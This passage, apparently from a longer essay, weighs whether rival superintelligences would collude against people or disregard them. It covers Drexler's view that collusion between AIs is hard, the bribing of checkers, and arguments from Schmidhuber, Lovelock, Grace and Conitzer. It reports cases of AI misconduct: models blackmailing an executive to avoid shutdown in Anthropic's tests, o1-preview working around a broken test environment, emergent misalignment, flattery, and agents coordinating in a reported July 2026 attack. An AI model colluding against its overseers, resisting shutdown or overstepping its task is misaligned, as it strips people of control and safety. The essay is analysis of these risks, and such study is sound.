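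Reading code has proved difficult even for ordinary programs. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 tournament received each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Programs have since improved. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that examined an opponent's code and adapted to it.

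A neural network is harder to read than such programs. Its weights describe it exactly, but people can't tell from a trillion numbers what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. A superintelligence would be much better at working this out, but it would be examining a mind about as capable as itself, which might be trying to deceive it. Intelligence helps with both hiding a plan and detecting a hidden one, and nobody knows which it helps more.

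One system could instead run a copy of the other and watch what it does. If both try this, each copy starts its own simulation, and the process never ends. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average, and two such programs always cooperate. But a superintelligence might recognise that it was in a simulation and behave well only there. It would also have to hand over its weights, which would give its rival a copy of everything it knew.

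I think Yudkowsky's most plausible reply to the objection is that the systems need to understand only the successor. They could write it from scratch in a form that both can check, without ever inspecting each other, though they would still have to transfer resources without a fight. People might also be able to take part, since a system that is easy for two rivals to check might be easier for people to check too.

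If none of this worked, the machines might fight, as Good feared when he wrote that there ought to be only one. The prediction that they cooperate would then be wrong, but people would not be much better off. Research that makes neural networks easier to read would help overseers find dangerous plans, but it could also make cooperation between AI systems more likely, because they might use the same tools to check each other's commitments. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues recommend paying attention to what AI agents can learn about one another.

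### Drexler on collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that people can prevent collusion between superintelligent systems fairly easily. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that superintelligence need not take the form of an agent with its own goals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later adaptation of one of its sections, argues that collusion tends to get harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some of them audit or compete with the others. Adding more systems can also make it harder.

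If each member of a conspiracy has an independent 5 percent chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is 90 percent with two members, 36 percent with 20, and less than 1 percent with 100. These figures depend on the members' chances being independent. If 20 systems all reason their way to the same bargain, they may be no more likely to give it away than two.

People could also reward a checker for exposing a conspiracy, but the reward might have to be large. Take a checker that wants as many paperclips as possible and values every unit of resources equally. A promise of half the universe with a 10 percent chance of success is worth 5 percent of the universe to it, so a reward of 1 percent wouldn't tempt it. That reward would be enough only if the conspiracy had less than a 2 percent chance of success. A checker whose goals had an upper limit would be much easier to win over,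 because it might prefer a small certain reward to a gamble on half the universe.

Drexler's systems might not be open to bribes. He discusses what Bostrom calls oracles, which answer questions and are not agents. A system with no goal beyond answering the present question has no reason to accept half the universe as a bribe. Yudkowsky's checker takes the bribe because it has a secret goal. Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether people can build very capable systems without such goals.

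The argument is therefore most convincing as advice to use many different AI systems, give them opposing jobs, and avoid making them agents. It is much less reassuring about the speculation here, which involves only two superintelligences, both agents that nobody is directing.

### Are several superintelligences safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who use a model of attack and defence to study whether a second superintelligence would survive, think people should hope it does. They imagine that each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If a single superintelligence wins, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but in a large population of superintelligences, about 10 percent will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

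If power is divided equally, the average share held by aligned superintelligences is the same whether there is one superintelligence or many. With one, people have a one-in-ten chance of getting everything, while with many they are almost certain to get about a tenth. Having many is much better for anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive, because a tenth of the available resources would be far more than people have now.

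But the calculation assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one is aligned is 19 percent with two independent systems and about 88 percent with 20. If all 20 come from similar training methods with the same flaw, the chance could be as low as 10 percent, the same as for a single system.

An aligned minority may also get a smaller share of the resources than its share of the power. Suppose three equally strong systems, one of them aligned, are dividing 100 units of resources. The two misaligned systems could attack the third together. If they have a 90 percent chance of winning and the fight destroys 20 units, leaving 80 for the winner, the pair can expect 72 units on average and the aligned system 8. A settlement that splits the 20 saved units evenly between the two sides gives the pair 82 and the aligned system 18. That is about half of the 33 it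 would get from an equal division, but people would still have an advocate with 18 percent of the resources.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that several superintelligences might fight long and pointless wars, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". On balance, they tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one, provided such wars are rare. Yudkowsky's argument is a problem for them even without a war, because if the misaligned systems merge, people face a single misaligned superintelligence.

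Other writers would rely on a diversity of AI systems from the start. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and a proposal for a varied ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another. It also reports evidence that AI agents can influence each other without central control. However, one system can correct another for its own purposes, and people would benefit only if at least some of the corrections favoured them.

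Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson take a similar approach in Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of their book *Gaming the Future*. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence that serves human interests, because it coordinates the intelligence of its members. They use "superintelligence" much more broadly than usual. They would rather add AIs to a system of checks and balances than build a single AI and trust its values. If people can't avoid creating entities with many different goals, they can't count on judging each goal correctly.

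One advantage of checks and balances is that they don't require anyone to solve alignment perfectly. But they protect people today partly because governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled all those roles, the same institutions might continue to check one another but stop protecting people.

### What people could bargain with

The fifth step of Yudkowsky's argument is that the machines would gain nothing by including people. In the example with 100 units, two machines that can take everything without losses split it 50–50, and people get nothing. But suppose people could destroy 10 units before being defeated, perhaps by wrecking power stations and chip factories. Without an agreement, the machines would have only 90 units to divide, so an agreement with people is worth 10. If people get half of that gain and the machines share the other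 half, people end up with 5 units and each machine with 47.5.

People don't need any chance of winning a fight to get this share. The same arithmetic applies if they can offer something that would add 10 units. In either case, people could put little trust in a promise to give them their share later, because the machines would have no reason to keep it once they safely controlled the power stations. People would have to receive their share in advance, in a form they could keep, or remain able to do the damage.

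People could also take sides. If their help gave one machine a 60 percent chance of winning a fight over the 80 surviving units, that machine and its human allies would expect to get 48 units in total. The machine can get 50 by making peace with its rival, so people couldn't offer it enough to fight. If their help raised the chance to 80 percent, the allies would expect 64, and people could offer the machine 55 and keep 9 for themselves. People can offer the machine more than peace would only if their help raises its chance of winning above 62.5 percent.

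If people's help raised one machine's chance of winning to 80 percent, its rival would expect only 16 from the fight, so the rival would have good reason to make a better offer, either to people or to the other machine. Siam benefited from a rivalry of this kind. Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, so in 1896 they agreed to leave the centre of the country independent, though Siam lost a good deal of territory to both.

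Taking sides between superintelligences would be far more dangerous, because an offer of human support is worth something only if a war between them is possible. People would also have to make the offer early, while the machines still depended on factories and power stations that people ran. That dependence might last for years in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people could lose their leverage before they had agreed on what to ask for. They would also lose it if the superintelligences merged, since the merged system would have no rival competing for human support.

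## Would they disregard humans?

People would need far less bargaining power if the machines cared about them. The speculation concludes that they would not, because two superintelligences that had each other to talk to would lose interest in people. But being interested in something is different from caring about it, as when a beetle collector kills the beetles that fascinate him and pins them to a board.

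### The weight of human interests

Suppose a superintelligence must choose between two dam sites. A dam in an empty valley would give 100 units of energy. A dam near a town would give 101, but it would flood the town, and the residents would lose homes and belongings worth 1,000 units. If the system gives human losses a weight of w, it values the site near the town at 101 − 1,000w.

| Weight (w) | Value of flooding the town | What the system does |
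|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | Builds in the empty valley |
| 0.0005 | 100.5 | Floods the town |
| 0 | 101 | Floods the town |
| −0.01 | 111 | Floods the town |

A system with zero weight is indifferent. It floods the town for one extra unit of energy, but would leave it alone if flooding it yielded only 99 units. A system with a negative weight is hostile, and with w = −0.01 it would flood the town even for only 91 units. A system with any weight above 0.001 spares the town, even if it finds the people there boring. Attention also matters because a system that cares about people but never looks at them might flood the town by mistake.

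### Frogs, politicians and superintelligences

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped develop a type of neural network widely used for speech recognition and translation, comes closer than most well-known AI researchers to the idea that superintelligences would disregard humans. In the BCG interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because they can compete or collaborate with them. Politicians, for example, pay attention to other politicians, and frogs to other frogs. He therefore expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in each other, and not so much in humans or ants.

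He finds this reassuring. People are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them, and he says that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. (A 2022 estimate puts them at about a fifth of that, which is still a lot of ants.)

In another interview, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber says that AIs will be fascinated by people until they understand life and civilisation. Later they will prefer their own kind and move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He also concedes that people have exterminated many species by accident. This concession seems more important than the frogs, because few of those species had bothered anyone and they died out when people took the forests they lived in.

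Schmidhuber's rule is that you should fear those who share your goals and have to fight you for them. By this rule, the second superintelligence has much more to fear from the first than people do. But a superintelligence could also harm people without sharing their goals if it needed the same resources, just as a farmer who ploughs a field destroys the nests of the mice living there.

### Would curiosity protect people?

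Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticise Schmidhuber in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, he proposed building superintelligent AIs whose single overriding goal was to find simple explanations for everything they had seen, and he reasoned that such AIs should value humans for producing science and art, which both involve a search for simplicity.

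Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with this goal has more efficient sources of data than living humans. It could build devices that each produce complicated data from a simple starting number, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. Suppose a device prints a million random-looking bits that a short program has computed from a 100-bit seed. The AI cannot explain the bits until it learns the seed, and then it can replace nearly all of them with the seed and the program. A computer chip can produce a million bits in a tiny fraction of a second, while a person talking at 39 bits a second would need about seven hours, and nobody could compress what they said into a 100-bit seed.

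Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber in 2009, after a conference talk. It is convincing against this goal. If a designer forbade such devices, the AI would look for the next easiest source of data, which might not be people either. But we can't infer from the objection what an AI with some other goal would do. Even if curiosity did protect people, by Schmidhuber's own account it would do so only until the AIs understood them.

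Schmidhuber was less cheerful in an earlier exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. There he quotes one of his own papers, which argues that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". Once someone publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, he argues, many users will give such systems many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. Which of these AIs multiply will depend on physics and the available resources, and the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good. This is hard to reconcile with the frogs unless the AIs that multiply also leave.

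### The price of Earth's sunlight

Schmidhuber's figure for sunlight is about right, since the Sun gives off roughly 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches Earth. Yudkowsky uses nearly the same number to argue for the opposite conclusion in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would give up about 0.000000045 percent of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but being rich doesn't lead him to do it.

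A superintelligence that gave human survival no weight would close the gap for even a tiny gain, but very little concern would be enough to keep it open. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. If crops turn 1 percent of sunlight into food, growing that food takes 80,000 gigawatts of sunlight, or about a twentieth of one percent of what reaches Earth. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that a superintelligence that cared about people could easily keep them alive. He objects to people who expect the size of the solar system to protect humans even from a superintelligence that doesn't care about them. Size helps, though, if the concern is very weak. A superintelligence willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would save them if it had the whole Sun, but might not if it had only one planet.

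It is less clear that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. His example is a 2024 security test in which the program that OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's set-up, started a new copy of the program, and made it output the secret string.

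OpenAI's agents were far more persistent in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face. But in both cases the systems were pursuing a result that somebody had asked for. The o1-preview model didn't go on to collect secret strings from every computer it could find. These cases are good evidence that training produces persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that it produces a drive to keep seeking more without limit.

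Yudkowsky has a further argument that doesn't depend on them. If training leaves a system with a hundred different goals, the system will have a reason to keep seeking more energy if even one of those goals would always be slightly better served by it. This would be more worrying if we knew that training produced goals more or less at random. We don't know whether it does, and nobody can yet check by reading a model's goals from its weights.

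### Lovelock's gardens

James Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would take over peacefully. He called them cyborgs, though he meant machines that design and build themselves. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), which he adapted from the book, says they will become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people.

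Lovelock thought nobody needed to be afraid, because "initially at least" the cyborgs would need organic life to keep the planet cool. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he said their own interests would oblige them to work with people to do this. He expected them to see people as people see plants, as extremely slow beings, and suggested their scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

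Lovelock's superior intelligence is benevolent in its effects, but he argues that it would act out of self-interest. That argument seems to protect forests and ocean algae, which help to cool the planet, better than it protects people, who are currently heating it. A machine that wanted a cool Earth would have a good reason to look after algae and a fairly good reason to shut down coal-fired power stations, even if their owners objected. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* adds that he expected the cyborgs to do their own geoengineering. They might not need the algae if they became good enough at it.

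Kew is a reminder that excellent protection may not be what the protected would choose. A superintelligence that was mildly fond of humans might keep only a few thousand of them, in good health, and consider that successful conservation.

### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a superintelligence would trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) takes the reply literally and asks why people don't.

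Ants could do useful work for humans, so a lack of anything to offer doesn't explain why we don't trade with them. They could clean pipes, chase away other insects, carry glue into cracks, or leave the house when asked. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, so $5 a day might be an attractive wage. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal at about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably come to less than 50 grams a day. The colony could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

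People also couldn't get this work by force, since killing ants doesn't clean anything. Grace concludes that the main obstacle is communication, because we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it. That obstacle wouldn't exist between AIs and people. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could follow, but people could still understand "go over there and we won't kill you."

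Grace is right that the usual comparison between humans and ants overlooks our ability to communicate. But as she acknowledges, an ant that could understand an offer would also need to remember it, plan around it and keep its side of the bargain. People can do all of this, though perhaps too slowly and unreliably for a superintelligence to bother trading with them. Communication also does not guarantee fair dealing. People can tell a horse what to do, yet they own it, and slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved but took their labour by force.

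Grace also concedes that at some point people may be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Ants can get into places we can't, whereas a superintelligence could presumably build a machine for any job a person does. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and even a person with no skills could be worth paying to get out of the way. Her argument makes a period of trade more likely but doesn't show that it would last.

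### What serving ants would involve

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve the ants' interests, and he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

In one scenario, they build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can only watch when the ants start dying. In another, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the ants. In a third, they are free to study but may take only actions that ants could recognise. They identify a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away, but they may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse.

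Later humans fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect Earth's anthills, which they regard as sacred and never alter. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop rapidly.

None of these humans is indifferent to ants, yet Conitzer finds none of the arrangements fully satisfactory. If he is right, making a superintelligence care about people would solve only part of the problem. It would have options that people had never imagined, so their instructions wouldn't cover those options. He suggests that solving the problem well might require answers to most of philosophy, including whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them without our help, but people might not like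 what it found. It might find, for example, that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.

Conitzer's argument is about an AI as far above people as people are above ants, and he suspects that many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. He also allows that some of his scenarios may not be so bad. Plenty of people would settle for the sacred anthill, where the ants live safely at home and never learn about the planets they might have visited. Indifference seems likely to produce a far worse result.

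### Trade, horses and the price of hay

Grace's talking ants could earn a living because they do some jobs more cheaply than people can. Economists have a more surprising result, called comparative advantage, in which trade helps both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Here machines take the place of the more productive country, and people take the place of the other:

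| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours to get 30 of each alone | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| People | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

When they trade, the people make 45 hot dogs and no buns, and the machines make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs. The people then swap 15 hot dogs for 30 of the machines' buns. Both groups end up with 30 of each, and the machines save an hour while the people save five. If the machines were a thousand times faster at both jobs, the people would still save their five hours.

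Trade works here because the machines give up more buns than people do for every hot dog they make. But the table assumes that the people still exist and still have a kitchen, some flour and enough to eat. It shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that people can live on what they earn.

Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work for $4 in electricity and wear. Nobody will pay the person more than about $4 for it. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, someone could work full time and still starve. The price of food may also go up, because machines might get $500 worth of energy by covering a field with solar panels, and would outbid anyone who wanted to grow potatoes there. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns of an outcome like this. *On comparative advantage and AGI* agrees that people would always have something useful to do,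 but not that the market would pay them enough for it.

Horses are the standard example. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85 percent, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Horses could surely still do some work, but it was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

The economist Wassily Leontief warned that human workers might be replaced by machines, as horses were. Unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982, which seemed to support him, but it has generally been far lower since. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith points out that new tasks for people have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. This is good evidence about machines that do part of the work, but not about a machine that can do everything, including any new tasks people think of.

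In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that AIs are not perfect substitutes for people in the way that engines were for horses. Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. A reader's comment on *What about the horses* objects that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Chips and electricity may stay scarce for a while, which would keep some work for people, but copying removes most other limits on the supply of AI workers.

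Tabarrok's best point seems to be about ownership. In the potato field example, a person who owns the field can lease it to the machines for up to $500 a day, buy food and never work again. A person who owns nothing has only $4. So property protects people whose labour can't support them, provided that the machines respect ownership. An indifferent superintelligence would respect human property only as long as seizing it required more resources than paying for it.

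### Training machines to care

The largest flaw in comparing people with ants is that ants played no part in designing the human brain, whereas people train AI systems and could try to train them to care about humans. Companies already collect ratings of a model's answers and adjust the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. Some also describe the character they hope the model will have. In a long "constitution" published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it deals with and those its actions affect.

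Training clearly changes how models behave, but it is harder to tell how deep the change goes. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. So a fairly small amount of further training can undo a model's apparent goodwill.

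In the same research, training on the flawed code did not have this effect when the requests explained that the code was for a class on computer security. Without that explanation, the model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code and applied it very broadly. This gives some reason for hope, because good intentions may generalise in the same way.

In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a fictional office. In one scenario, the model read company emails and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials. In a more contrived scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so we can't infer from these figures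 how often this would happen in a real office. But the models that blackmailed the executive did not disregard him, since they used what they had read in his emails to try to stop the shutdown.

Newer models have done better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever behaved like this in such tests. But it often recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition, it misbehaved more in some cases. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model cares about people if the model recognised the test.

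Another goal can also outweigh concern for people, as apparently happened when agents with ethical doubts joined the July 2026 attack anyway. In terms of the dam example, they may have given some weight to people outside the task, but too little. That is roughly what one would expect if training rewarded success at tasks far more often than restraint.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an experiment on beetles to show how a selection process can miss its purpose. In the late 1970s the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred groups of beetles for slow population growth. The breeding slowed growth by whatever means were available. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some developed a taste for larvae. None ate less, which is the change a person might have hoped for.

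In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because the model had become overly flattering. People tend to like praise, so training a model for approval can teach it to praise users instead of helping them. OpenAI could fix this because the flattery was obvious, but a company can't train away a fault it doesn't notice. A superintelligence might behave well only as long as it depended on people.

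None of this rules out training an AI system to care about humans. Unlike Wade's beetles, AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly explain what they value and why. A superintelligence would probably understand what people want better than any earlier system, but it could do so without caring about it. And if Schmidhuber is right about users, even if one company succeeded, someone else could build a system with different goals.

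### AI as a tool

All of these arguments assume that the systems will make the decisions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it a tool that people can and should keep under control.

They distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little damage if nobody gives it access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. They expect companies to hand over important decisions slowly, because mistakes are expensive and someone is legally responsible for them. They would also rely on familiar precautions, such as giving each system only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and shutting it off automatically when something goes wrong. As AI does more of the work, more people's jobs would consist of telling it what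 to do and checking the results.

On this view, whether an AI cares about people matters much less. A lathe cannot care about its operator's fingers, so workshops protect them with guards and an emergency switch.

The July 2026 attack partly supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it a security failure, since OpenAI could have closed the storage system through which the agents met. But the agents worked together for days at one of the companies best placed to supervise them, and nobody was directing them in any useful sense. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce supervision, because a system that needs constant checking saves customers less money.

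Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a superintelligence to arrive suddenly, and their confidence that people can control AI depends heavily on this. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, people can find out which precautions fail and replace them. A takeoff of a few weeks would leave little time to learn from failures, and the system might be able to get access that nobody had given it. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the speculation describes near-future AI, but it is much less reassuring if two superintelligences already exist.
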